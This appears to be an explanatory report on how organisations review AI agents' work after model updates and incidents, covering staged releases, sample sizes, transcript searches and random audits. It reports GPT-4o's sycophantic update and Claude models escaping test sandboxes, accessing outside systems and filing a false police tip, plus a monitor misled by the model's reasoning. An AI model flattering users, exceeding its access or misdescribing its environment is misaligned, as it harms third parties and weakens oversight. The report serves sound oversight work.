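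An update to one system can also affect another. In CERRE's example, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to monitor them for deterioration on the ward. The ward system sets looser alarm thresholds for patients the first system rates as low-risk. If the first vendor recalibrates its model, the ward system may perform worse even though it hasn't changed. The same can happen to an agent that works from another agent's summaries.

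### Changes nobody announces

Most deployers reach a model through an endpoint, an address where a provider runs the model and answers requests. The provider can change what runs there without changing the name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers asked 189 endpoints from 10 providers for a single word or word fragment. They recorded the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers and looked for sudden shifts. They concluded that undisclosed changes are widespread.

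The method can't show whether behaviour got worse. The researchers had no independent record of real changes, and a shift in probabilities may have a harmless cause, such as new hardware. Still, a shift gives a deployer a reason to investigate, and each test uses fewer than 50 tokens (the fragments of text that models process).

Asking for a dated version gives only partial protection. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes how a model's configuration may differ from the one people evaluated, even when its name is the same and the provider considers it unchanged. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual test of Claude models, a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced change in the provider's infrastructure, but one failure is weak evidence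 of that because models also vary from one run to the next.

*Silent Updates* (2026) points out that such changes weaken the link between published evaluations and the system people use. A deployer can run a fixed set of test tasks every day and record the results. This takes no reviewer time unless the results change.

### How often changes cause failures

The best-known evidence comes from ordinary software. Google's *Introduction* to site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large computer services running, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* covers thousands of incident reports from between 2010 and 2017. New program versions triggered 37% of outages and new settings another 31%. Changes in users' behaviour triggered 9%, changes at a service provider 5% and hardware 2%.

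These figures don't show how risky each change is. A company that changes its services all day will trace most outages to a recent change, even if only one change in a thousand goes wrong. Outages are also easy to notice, but a service can keep running normally while an agent sends a few wrong refunds.

Other software companies provide less direct evidence. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports that the navigation company Waze estimates it can prevent a quarter of its incidents by releasing new versions to a small share of traffic first. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen (2025), reports that CloudKitchens now releases over 80% of its service updates this way. This figure doesn't measure how often the company's updates fail.

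For AI models, researchers have mostly measured regressions, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) covers six model updates and six benchmarks and finds that an update can raise average accuracy while breaking individual cases. No single signal predicted which cases would break. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two versions' probabilities worked better on harder mathematics and code. A deployer therefore can't rely on the new model's confidence to choose which tasks to check.

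The number of regressions also depends on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5 produced regressions in 4.8% of cases with one prompt and 11.5% with another. A vendor's test results can't show a deployer how the new model will work with the deployer's own prompts.

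There is little evidence on agents. None of these studies measured how often a working agent caused harm before and after an update, and *No Universal Signal* leaves changes to prompts and to the software around an agent for future work. An agent may notice a bad step and recover, or it may build on it, so regression rates for single answers could be too high or too low for agents. These rates are a reason to check an agent after an update, but they don't show how often to expect faults.

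### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented bad update to a widely used AI model was OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

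The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discourage it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't specifically flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable results over these impressions and released the update.

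OpenAI then watched early usage and user feedback for two days. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a roughly 24-hour rollback to the previous version.

A larger trial wouldn't have solved the problem. The trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so adding users could have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. Nobody had told the testers exactly what to look for, so they noticed a problem that no measurement covered.

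OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effects to be fairly subtle.

The case is easier to judge in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about an update that turned out fine. If testers had doubts about most updates, blocking a release whenever they had doubts would stop most releases. A less disruptive response is to ask uneasy testers for the conversations that worried them, run both the old and new versions on many similar conversations,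 and count the differences.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a small share of the work goes to the new version while the old one does the rest. Software engineers call the first stage a canary. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives an example in which a broken version fails 20% of the requests it handles. If it receives 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail.

Suppose an update raises the fault rate in the running example from 0.2% to 0.8%. A full release would raise weekly faults from 20 to 80. If the new version handled only 5% of tasks, it would produce 4 faults a week and the old version would produce 19. The organisation should count each version's faults separately, because a rise in the total from 20 to 23 would look like ordinary variation.

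Running both versions at once also makes the comparison fairer. When this week's new version is compared with last week's old one, a holiday or a new customer can look like an effect of the update. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide for a release tool, recommends comparing the new version with a fresh copy of the old one that starts at the same time and gets the same amount and type of traffic. For agents, software should assign tasks at random, since a manager who chooses them may give the new version the easy ones. Reviewers shouldn't know which version did a task, or they may examine the new one's work more closely.

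Agents complicate this method in two ways. A task may take hours or days, so the stage has to last at least as long as the longest task, and the same version should do a task from start to finish. The two versions may also work on the same records. If the new version enters a wrong address and the old one sends a parcel there, the old version may appear to be at fault.

The organisation must keep the old version available in case it needs to go back. Going back is also an update, and *The Impact of Backbone Evolution* found that returning to the earlier model after a successful upgrade can cause substantially more regressions than the upgrade did. Restoring the old version also doesn't undo actions the new one has already taken, such as sending emails.

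### How many reviews a comparison takes

Even with a fair comparison, rare faults make it hard to tell two versions apart. Let p₁ and p₂ be their fault rates. A standard approximation for the number of reviews needed per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good versions would appear to differ in 5% of comparisons. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a real difference of the given size. For fault rates of 0.2% and 0.8%, this gives about 2,200 reviews per version.

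That is more than two weeks of the running example's budget for the new version alone, and more than four weeks for both. It also assumes that reviewers notice every fault. If they notice 39%, as in *Looks Fine to Me*, they see apparent rates of 0.08% and 0.31% and need far more reviews:

| New version's fault rate (old version: 0.2%) | Reviews per version, nothing missed | Reviews per version, 39% caught | Weeks to review both, 39% caught |
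|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 11,700 | 30,000 | 60 |
| 0.8% | 2,200 | 5,600 | 11 |
| 2% | 520 | 1,400 | 3 |
| 5% | 170 | 450 | 1 |

Exact tests need somewhat more reviews when few faults are expected. If reviewers had the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, distinguishing a fault rate of 0.8% from one of 0.2% would take about 16,000 reviews per version. Reviewing both versions would take most of a year.

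A small first stage doesn't slow this comparison down. If the new version gets 5% of the work, it does 500 tasks a week. Reviewers can check all of those and 500 of the old version's, which is as many as they can handle. Giving the new version more work would expose more people to its faults without producing evidence any faster.

If an organisation already knows the old version's fault rate from long experience, reviewers can check only the new version. On average, 1,000 perfect reviews find two faults at a rate of 0.2% and eight at 0.8%. A rule that stops the update at six or more faults would catch the worse version about 81% of the time and stop an unchanged one about 2% of the time. This takes only a week, but it brings back the problems of comparing different periods, and few organisations know their old fault rate that well.

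### Running both versions on the same tasks

An organisation can make better use of its reviewers by giving the old and new versions the same tasks and using software to find the differences. *RADE* (2026) defines a simple measure, the share of requests for which the two versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, refusing, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. Reviewers can then look at the requests where the outcomes differ, though a difference isn't necessarily a fault, since the new version may have corrected an old mistake.

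Suppose the organisation runs both versions on 10,000 stored tasks and the outcomes differ in 300. Reviewing those takes 30 hours at six minutes each. If the new version has 80 faults and the old one 20, at least 60 of the faults are new. If these all change the outcome, at least one in five of the 300 tasks contains a new fault. In a random sample of the new version's work, only 1 in 125 tasks would contain any fault. Reviewers who catch 39% of faults would find at least 23 new ones in less than a third of a week's budget. The catch rate might also be higher, because faults are no longer rare in this set.

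An agent can make different choices on the same task even when nothing has changed, so an organisation comparing the old and new versions should also run the old version twice as a baseline. If those two runs differ on 250 tasks, and the old and new versions differ on 300, most of the 300 differences may have nothing to do with the update.

Copies of tasks must not have real effects. Google describes copying live traffic to a test system and discarding the responses, which works when the system only answers requests. An agent that sends emails or payments would need a simulated environment, and a simulated customer may not reply as a real one would. The two runs can also diverge after the first different action, which makes later steps hard to compare.

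Software that compares only the type of outcome can miss faults. *RADE*'s measure will treat two versions that both issue a refund as the same, even if one pays ten times too much, so the comparison also has to check details such as amounts, recipients and deleted files. *Test Before You Deploy* found regressions in simple requirements of this kind, including a case where Sonnet 4 returned JavaScript instead of Python. A comparison also won't reveal a mistake that both versions make.

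Automated comparison should therefore come first, because it can cover thousands of tasks and detect changes far too small to show up in 1,000 weekly human reviews. People should then judge the differences it finds and read some of the new version's transcripts from start to finish without a fixed checklist. They can recognise a large rise in faults within days, and they may notice an unfamiliar kind of bad behaviour, as OpenAI's testers did. They can't reliably detect a doubling in the fault rate from 0.2% to 0.4%, and even if they find no faults in the first week, the rate could have quadrupled.

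When an agent gets a new model or tool, reviewers restart the sampling plan used at launch. They don't need to restart it for a corrected spelling mistake in the prompt if the comparison finds no differences beyond the baseline. Risk scores based on the old version's faults may need the same check.

### When rules require a new review

Regulators of products that contain AI also have to decide which updates need a new review. In the United States, the maker of a medical device may need new authorisation from the FDA before changing its AI software. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an optional alternative, in which the maker submits a plan for future changes along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

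The plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The maker sets the pass marks in advance, which makes it harder to excuse a bad result later. The assessment must also cover the combined effect of all the changes. This addresses the problem OpenAI had with GPT-4o, where changes that each looked good were harmful in combination.

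At a January 2025 webinar, the FDA gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of a drug. The system's plan allows the maker to speed up detection as long as accuracy stays above a set level. An update that makes image processing 20% faster with equivalent accuracy doesn't need a new application, but a version for a different dose of the drug does, because the plan doesn't cover that change.

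A deployer could write a similar plan for an agent. It might allow a new model version to go live if the old and new versions have both run on 10,000 stored tasks, reviewers have checked the differences, and the new version has attempted no deletion that the old one didn't. The plan should cover only a few specific changes, as the FDA advises, and would not cover a new permission.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include those used in recruitment and some medical devices, to pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, before they go on the market. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. A change is a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's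 intended purpose. The Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. Changes that a provider has specified in advance for a system that keeps learning don't count, as under the American plans.

The rules are less clear when a vendor replaces the underlying model. CERRE considers recruitment software whose accuracy changes significantly after such a replacement, and concludes that whether this is a substantial modification depends partly on what was anticipated in the first assessment. It wants the Commission's forthcoming guidelines to include examples of changes that do and do not qualify. A company that substantially modifies another provider's high-risk system also takes on the provider's legal duties, so deployers need to know which changes count.

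These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

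This exemption gives providers a reason to leave old systems unchanged or to describe a major change as a minor one. Google describes a similar reaction in traditional software organisations. When operations teams add checks before each launch, developers respond with fewer "launches" and more "incremental updates", and they split products up so that fewer features need a launch review.

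## Review after an incident

After an incident, an organisation has to search past transcripts for other cases of the same kind and, for a while, review more of the agent's new work. The search ends when people have gone through the records, but the extra review has no natural end, so someone has to decide in advance what will end it.

### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

Anthropic carried out the largest published retrospective review after an incident at OpenAI. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and accessed an outside company's systems. Anthropic then checked whether its own models had done anything similar, and described the review in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

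The review began on Thursday 23 July. It covered cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model has to attack a practice target, and aimed to find runs where Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. Anthropic stopped all such evaluations the same day. By Friday it had identified three incidents, among 141,006 runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. Reading every transcript at six minutes each would have taken people about 14,100 hours, which is nearly three years of the review budget in the running example.

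Anthropic notified the affected organisations on Monday 27 July. The two it could reach hadn't noticed anything. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months, and Anthropic began looking only because a competitor had published its own failure. Routine sampling might have found the cases sooner. But according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran and generally ran automated checks on only a sample of the other transcripts afterwards.

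The first search also missed an incident. Anthropic had used an AI agent to help because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August, while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth incident, from January, older than the other three. Reading the original 141,006 transcripts more carefully would not have found this incident, because it was not among them.

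Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including those from many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those in a second scan, which found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but weak test of the search. A search that catches only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, Anthropic could be 95% confident only that its search catches at least 47% of incidents like these. Even that figure is optimistic, because the company already knew about the four when it ran the wider search, and they resembled one another. An incident that left different traces might be harder to find.

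The speed of the first review affected its explanation of the incidents as well as its count. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, partly because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Telling the affected organisations within days was still right, since they had systems to repair. An organisation can notify people quickly while calling its first count and explanation provisional.

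### Where a look-back loses cases

A look-back can lose a case at three points. The selection may leave out the transcript, the automated search may not flag it, or the person who reads it may not recognise the problem. If the chances at each step are independent,

share of cases found = share selected × share flagged × share recognised

If each of the three steps catches 90% of the cases that reach it, the look-back finds 73% of all cases. In Anthropic's first search, the selection contained three of the four incidents now known, so the search could have found at most 75% of them even if the later steps had worked perfectly.

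An agent's account of its work can mislead an automated search. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on three of the incidents. In the most worrying one, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it relied on the model's reasoning, which described the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. But in another incident, the monitor would probably have found nothing if the model's reasoning had not described the harm. It therefore makes sense to run a search twice, with and without the agent's reasoning.

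Reviewers can also dismiss real problems that a search has found. Anthropic reports that when it used automated monitors to find flawed training environments, human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in use for longer. Most flags in a look-back are likely to be false, as in ordinary review, so reviewers have the same reason to expect a false alarm. Having a second person read a sample of the dismissed flags would show how often reviewers dismiss correct ones.

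Suppose the agent in the running example emails one client's data to another, and the organisation has kept six months of transcripts, about 260,000. Software selects the 20,000 in which the agent sent something to an outside address. An automated monitor flags 400 of these, which people read in 40 hours. They then spend another 20 hours reading a random sample of 200 from the other 19,600.

If reviewers find no faults in those 200, the fault rate could still be as high as 1.5% by the rule of three, or nearly 300 missed cases, even if the reviewers made no mistakes. The sample can reveal that the search failed badly, but it can't show that the search found nearly everything. The organisation should also check a few hundred of the 240,000 transcripts that the software left out for any outside email, which would mean that the selection was wrong. This check is much faster than a full review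 because it needs only software or a quick glance.

### The false police tip

Anthropic later found more cases in its search. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes unintended actions by Claude on real websites and servers, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier incidents.

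According to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), most of them came from the review that had begun in July. Anthropic first concentrated on cybersecurity evaluations, then added other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, including tests that allowed access on purpose. It initially searched these runs only for incidents as severe as the earlier ones. When it found none, it broadened the search to milder cases. It was still scanning a much larger pool of lower-risk transcripts when it published the report.

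Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports one of the milder cases. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through a form on a police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. It was working on a test that had it make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip went to the site's spam and never reached investigators.

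Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to notify them. In July, it had notified outside organisations three days after identifying the incidents.

The July search began five days after the tip, so the transcript existed throughout the search. The search was for internet access from environments that should have had none. This test was supposed to use real websites, so the internet access in its transcript would have looked normal.

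When reviewers are scarce, it makes sense to start with the most severe cases, because those victims need to know first. But if the cause of a milder fault is still active, the fault can recur before anyone reviews it. Anthropic shut down the testing process behind the tip only after finding it, so the process could have sent more false reports in the meantime. A rough early pass could reduce this risk without taking much human time. Software could list every form agents had submitted to outside websites, and a person could look through the sites before anyone judged individual transcripts.

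As Rijo points out, Anthropic doesn't report how many cases it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or how often the behaviour occurred. Ten false forms in a thousand runs would call for a very different response from ten in a hundred million. An organisation that does its own look-back should record these numbers so that it can decide how much extra review the agent should get.

### Switching rules from acceptance sampling

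Factories have long had rules for raising and lowering the level of inspection. Under the international standard ISO 2859-1, inspectors take a sample from each batch of goods and accept the batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defective items. The standard's switching rules determine when inspectors move from normal to tightened inspection, when they move back, and when they stop accepting batches.

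Tightened inspection usually keeps the same sample size but allows fewer defective items. In one of the standard's plans, inspectors check 125 items and accept the lot if they find no more than three defective items under normal inspection, or two under tightened inspection. The tightened limit lowers the chance of accepting a lot with 1% defective items from 96% to 87%, and a lot with 3% from 48% to 27%.

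An organisation could treat each week of an agent's work as a lot. One possible translation for the running example, with 1,000 random reviews a week, is:

| | Factory lots | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten when | 2 of 5 or fewer consecutive lots fail | 2 of 5 or fewer consecutive weeks have 3 or more faults found, or reviewers find one severe fault |
| What changes | Usually the same sample, with fewer defects allowed | The agent does 5,000 tasks instead of 10,000, and a week fails at 2 faults |
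| Return to normal when | 5 lots in a row pass | 5 weeks in a row pass |
| Stop when | 5 lots in total have failed under tightened inspection | 5 weeks in total have failed under tightened review, or the severe fault happens again |
| Restart when | The supplier has acted and the responsible authority expects it to work; inspection restarts at the tightened level | Someone has found the cause and tested the repair; review restarts at the tightened level |

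As at launch, halving the agent's work doubles the share of it that people review. The standard also allows reduced inspection after a long good record, provided production is steady.

Suppose reviewers notice 39% of faults. An agent with the expected fault rate of 0.2% would trigger tightened review by chance about once in three years. If the rate rose to 1%, the two failed weeks needed to trigger tightened review would occur within a little under three weeks on average, and about 260 faults would get through in that time. Tightened review would then last about five and a half weeks before the agent stopped, and roughly 250 more faults would get through.

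A limit of two failed weeks instead of five would stop the bad agent after just over two weeks of tightened review. But it would also have about a 41% chance of stopping an agent that had returned to 0.2%, compared with 11% under the five-week limit. The two-week limit is better where stopping an agent does little harm.

These rules also depend on the catch rate. If reviewers notice only 13.6% of faults, the agent with a 1% fault rate takes an average of about 19 weeks to trigger tightened review. In the table, one severe fault, such as a deleted customer database, is therefore enough to raise the level of review, and a second is enough to stop that kind of task.

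An organisation can remove an agent's access to email in minutes, whereas a factory can't easily change its product overnight. When the organisation knows which action caused the harm, it should first remove the access that allowed it. The most useful part of the standard is that it requires evidence before inspection returns to normal. Without a written rule for ending the extra review, the decision tends to depend on how impatient managers are and how long ago the incident was.

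Anthropic has used conditions of this kind. In April 2026, before it discovered the incidents, it found that it was producing training environments faster than it was checking them, and it froze all changes to them for about a month. Anthropic reports that during the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only once they had been repaired. In October it turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches behaviour like Claude's. That condition is better than a fixed date, but its value depends on how Anthropic tests the monitoring, because a monitor that catches every known case may still miss a new kind.

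### Whether raised review is worth it

The best argument for increasing review after an incident is that similar faults cluster. All four of Anthropic's severe incidents occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner, in environments with the same kind of misconfiguration. Three of the four were in the first 141,006 transcripts searched, about 0.03% as many as in the wider search. Four of the runs were repeats of a single evaluation and affected the same organisation.

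If faults in the running example cluster in the same way, reviewers should concentrate on tasks like the one that went wrong. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 weekly tasks involve suppliers' invoices, and these contain 10 of the week's 20 faults. Reviewing all 500 takes 50 hours and, at a catch rate of 39%, finds about four faults. Reviewing 500 random tasks would find an average of about 0.4.

However, clustering is a stronger reason to look back through old transcripts than to review later work. Once someone has corrected the cause, the cluster should end, and the harm left to find is in those old transcripts. Extra review of new work is most valuable while the cause is unknown or the fix is untested. After that, reviewers may spend many hours confirming that the fix still works, which an automated test can often do better.

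Another argument for more review after an incident is that people pay more attention just after a failure. There is little evidence for this, and in *Looks Fine to Me* the improvement seemed to disappear after a single correct task. Doubling the same reviewers' load would use up some of the extra attention, so an organisation that wants more review should borrow people or slow the agent down.

Reviewers who have just dealt with one kind of fault may also look mainly for that kind. This can happen even with software, as in Anthropic's search, where the first criteria followed the OpenAI incident so closely that they suited severe breaches from sealed environments but not a false form on an ordinary website. After an incident, reviewers should therefore spend some of their time on tasks other than the affected ones, without looking for a particular fault.

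### Regression to the mean

After an incident, faults often become less frequent even if nobody does anything. Organisations tend to act after an unusually bad period, which is usually followed by a more ordinary one. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Similarly, when road authorities put speed cameras where crashes have recently peaked, some of the later fall in crashes would have happened without the cameras.

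Suppose incidents at an organisation occur independently, at an average of two a month, and its managers double review after any month with five or more. Such months happen by chance about once in 19 months and contain an average of 5.4 incidents. Even if the extra review had no effect, the following month would average two incidents, a fall of 63%, and the managers would probably conclude that the review had worked.

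Comparing the later months with the average from before the peak removes most of this illusion. If the organisation has several similar agents, it can also give the extra review to a random half of them and compare the two groups. Because faults are rare, the comparison may take months to show a difference, but it will at least stop people from crediting the extra review with a fall in faults that happened in both groups.

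A look-back can turn up more faults even when an agent's behaviour hasn't got worse. Anthropic reported three severe incidents in July, a fourth in September and a range of milder cases in October. Over those months it was searching more transcripts for more kinds of fault, so the reports don't show that Claude's behaviour got worse. When a search like this ends, the count of new cases will fall even if behaviour hasn't improved. Managers should date each fault by when it happened, and compare periods only where reviewers searched equally hard.

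### Senior sign-off

Some organisations respond to an incident by requiring a more senior person to approve later work. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon, after a series of outages, would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed how large a part AI had played in the outages. A later drop in outages would not by itself show that such a rule had helped, because outages might have become rarer after a bad run anyway.

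There is a reasonable case for requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes. Advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* caught far more silent defects than beginners did, and engineers may prepare a change more carefully if they know a senior colleague will read it. But there are few senior engineers, and where most people use AI tools, the rule covers nearly every change. If five senior engineers share 1,000 approvals a week and each approval takes 15 minutes, each engineer needs 50 hours a week for approvals alone, so they will either delay the work or stop reading it properly.

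A narrower rule would use senior reviewers' time better. It could apply only to changes that might take down a critical service, whether or not the engineer used AI, since the harm is the same. It could also end after a set number of approved changes without a serious fault, provided someone records how often the reviewers ask for corrections. If they approve everything for two months, either the changes are sound or the reviewers have stopped checking them carefully, and the organisation should find out which before it extends the rule.

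## Review at random

In ordinary weeks, reviewers tend to read what an automated monitor has flagged, and after an incident they look for the fault they have just seen. With a random sample, they read tasks that nobody suspects. This stops few faults, fewer than one a week in the running example if reviewers catch 39%, but it gives the organisation a fair estimate of the fault rate and some chance of finding a kind of fault that no monitor looks for. Also, nobody can predict which tasks the sample will include.

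### Measuring the fault rate

If every task has the same chance of review, then

fault rate ≈ faults found / (reviews × catch rate)

Suppose reviewers read 10,000 random tasks over ten weeks and find eight faults. If they catch 39% of faults, the estimated fault rate is 0.21%, close to the true rate of 0.2%, or 1 in 500. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would average out at the true rate over many repeated samples. A single estimate can still be well off, since eight faults are consistent with any rate from about 0.09% to 0.4%.

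The chances of review don't have to be equal, as long as the organisation knows them. If each payment has a 20% chance of review and every other task has a 5% chance, a fault found in a payment counts as five faults and one found elsewhere counts as twenty. Adding up these weights (the Horvitz-Thompson estimator) again gives an unbiased estimate of the total number of faults, before any correction for missed faults. The method doesn't work if some tasks have no chance of review, because nothing in the sample can represent them.

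If the assumed catch rate is wrong, the estimated fault rate will be wrong too. If the reviewers in the example really catch 13.6% of faults, their eight finds imply a fault rate of 0.59%, nearly three times as high. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) faces this problem when it audits a random sample of individual tax returns for its National Research Program. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report from Congress's audit office, the audits imply that individuals underreport $145 billion in tax a year. The IRS then applies a statistical correction for what its examiners missed, which raises the figure to $278 billion. By the agency's own estimate, then, trained examiners found only about half of the underreported tax, and the IRS had not studied why they missed the rest.

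The estimates also take years to produce. The IRS published its figures for 2014–2016 in October 2022, and GAO notes that the IRS's projections for 2020 and 2021 generally assume that taxpayers' compliance hadn't changed. An organisation that gives its agent a new model every few months can't assume that the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

### Reviewing only what a monitor flags

Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of the week's 10,000 tasks, and reviewers read only those. The flagged tasks contain 8 of the week's 20 faults, and reviewers find about three. Dividing the three by the 1,000 reviews and correcting for the catch rate gives a fault rate of 0.8%, four times the true rate of 0.2%. Dividing the three by all 10,000 tasks, without the correction, gives 0.03%, less than a sixth of the true rate. Nobody can work out the true rate from these records, because they hold no information about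 the 12 faults in the other 9,000 tasks.

The problem gets worse if the organisation trains the monitor on these records. Suppose most of the flagged tasks are refunds. The records will show faults in refunds every week and none in data exports, because nobody reviewed any. The monitor will then rate refunds as riskier than before and exports as safe, so exports will be even less likely to be reviewed. If someone later corrects the refund instructions, reviewers will find almost no faults and the agent will seem fixed, even though the faults in exports continue.

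The IRS avoids much of this by keeping random audits separate from targeted ones. It audits about 15,000 returns a year at random and chooses others because they seem likely to reveal unpaid tax, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). It uses only the random audits to train its main risk score and to estimate underreported income, so earlier scores don't determine which audits train later ones.

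Because of this independence, random audits burden many people who have done nothing wrong. Critics have objected to this, and the programme has been shrinking. Reviewing an agent's correct work harms nobody in the same way, but it takes hours that reviewers could spend on tasks more likely to contain a fault.

### One set of audits for both purposes

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom work at the IRS, tested whether a single set of audits could both recover money and measure underreporting. They took the returns from the random programme for 2006 to 2014, whose audit results were already known, and treated them as the whole population. Each method could select 600 of more than 10,000 returns to audit each year. Results arrived a year late, as they mostly do at the IRS, so every method started with two years of random choices.

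The obvious way to raise revenue is to audit the returns with the highest predicted underpayment. The researchers compared this with a method of their own, Adaptive Bin Sampling. It groups returns by predicted underpayment and draws more heavily from the riskier groups, choosing at random within each one. Every return keeps a known chance of an audit, so the weighting described above still works. The researchers ran each method on 20 different subsets of the data:

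| How the method chose returns | Revenue found | Average error of the estimate | Spread between runs | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| The same, with about a tenth at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

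The first three methods are too close in revenue to separate, but their estimates differ. Always picking the riskiest returns gave estimates that were consistently wrong, though fairly similar from run to run. Adaptive Bin Sampling was right on average, but its spread of 31% means that any one run could easily miss by a third.

An agency gets only one run, so the typical error of a single run matters most. The second method had the smallest, about 10% with bias and spread combined. It estimates the total with a model that reuses what it learned in earlier years, whereas Adaptive Bin Sampling starts afresh each year. Henderson and colleagues still consider estimates from such a model unacceptable for many public agencies, because nothing guarantees that the bias will stay small.

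A company with an AI agent can accept some bias, but it would have much less data to train a model on. Nearly half of the randomly chosen tax returns were wrong by at least $200, while only 1 in 500 of the agent's tasks is faulty. A model trained on eight faults would be little use for estimating faults in the tasks nobody has read. Taking a separate random sample and applying simple arithmetic is probably a better start. The tax results suggest that this needn't greatly reduce the benefit of targeted review, since giving up about a tenth of the targeted audits lowered revenue by at most 5%.

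### Faults that leave no trace in the file

Random reviews are also worth doing in more depth than ordinary ones. In SNAP, the programme that helps low-income Americans buy food, each state draws a random sample of households every month, and auditors re-examine the files, interview the recipients again and collect new information. This extra work can uncover income that a household never reported, and the auditors record the cause of each error they find.

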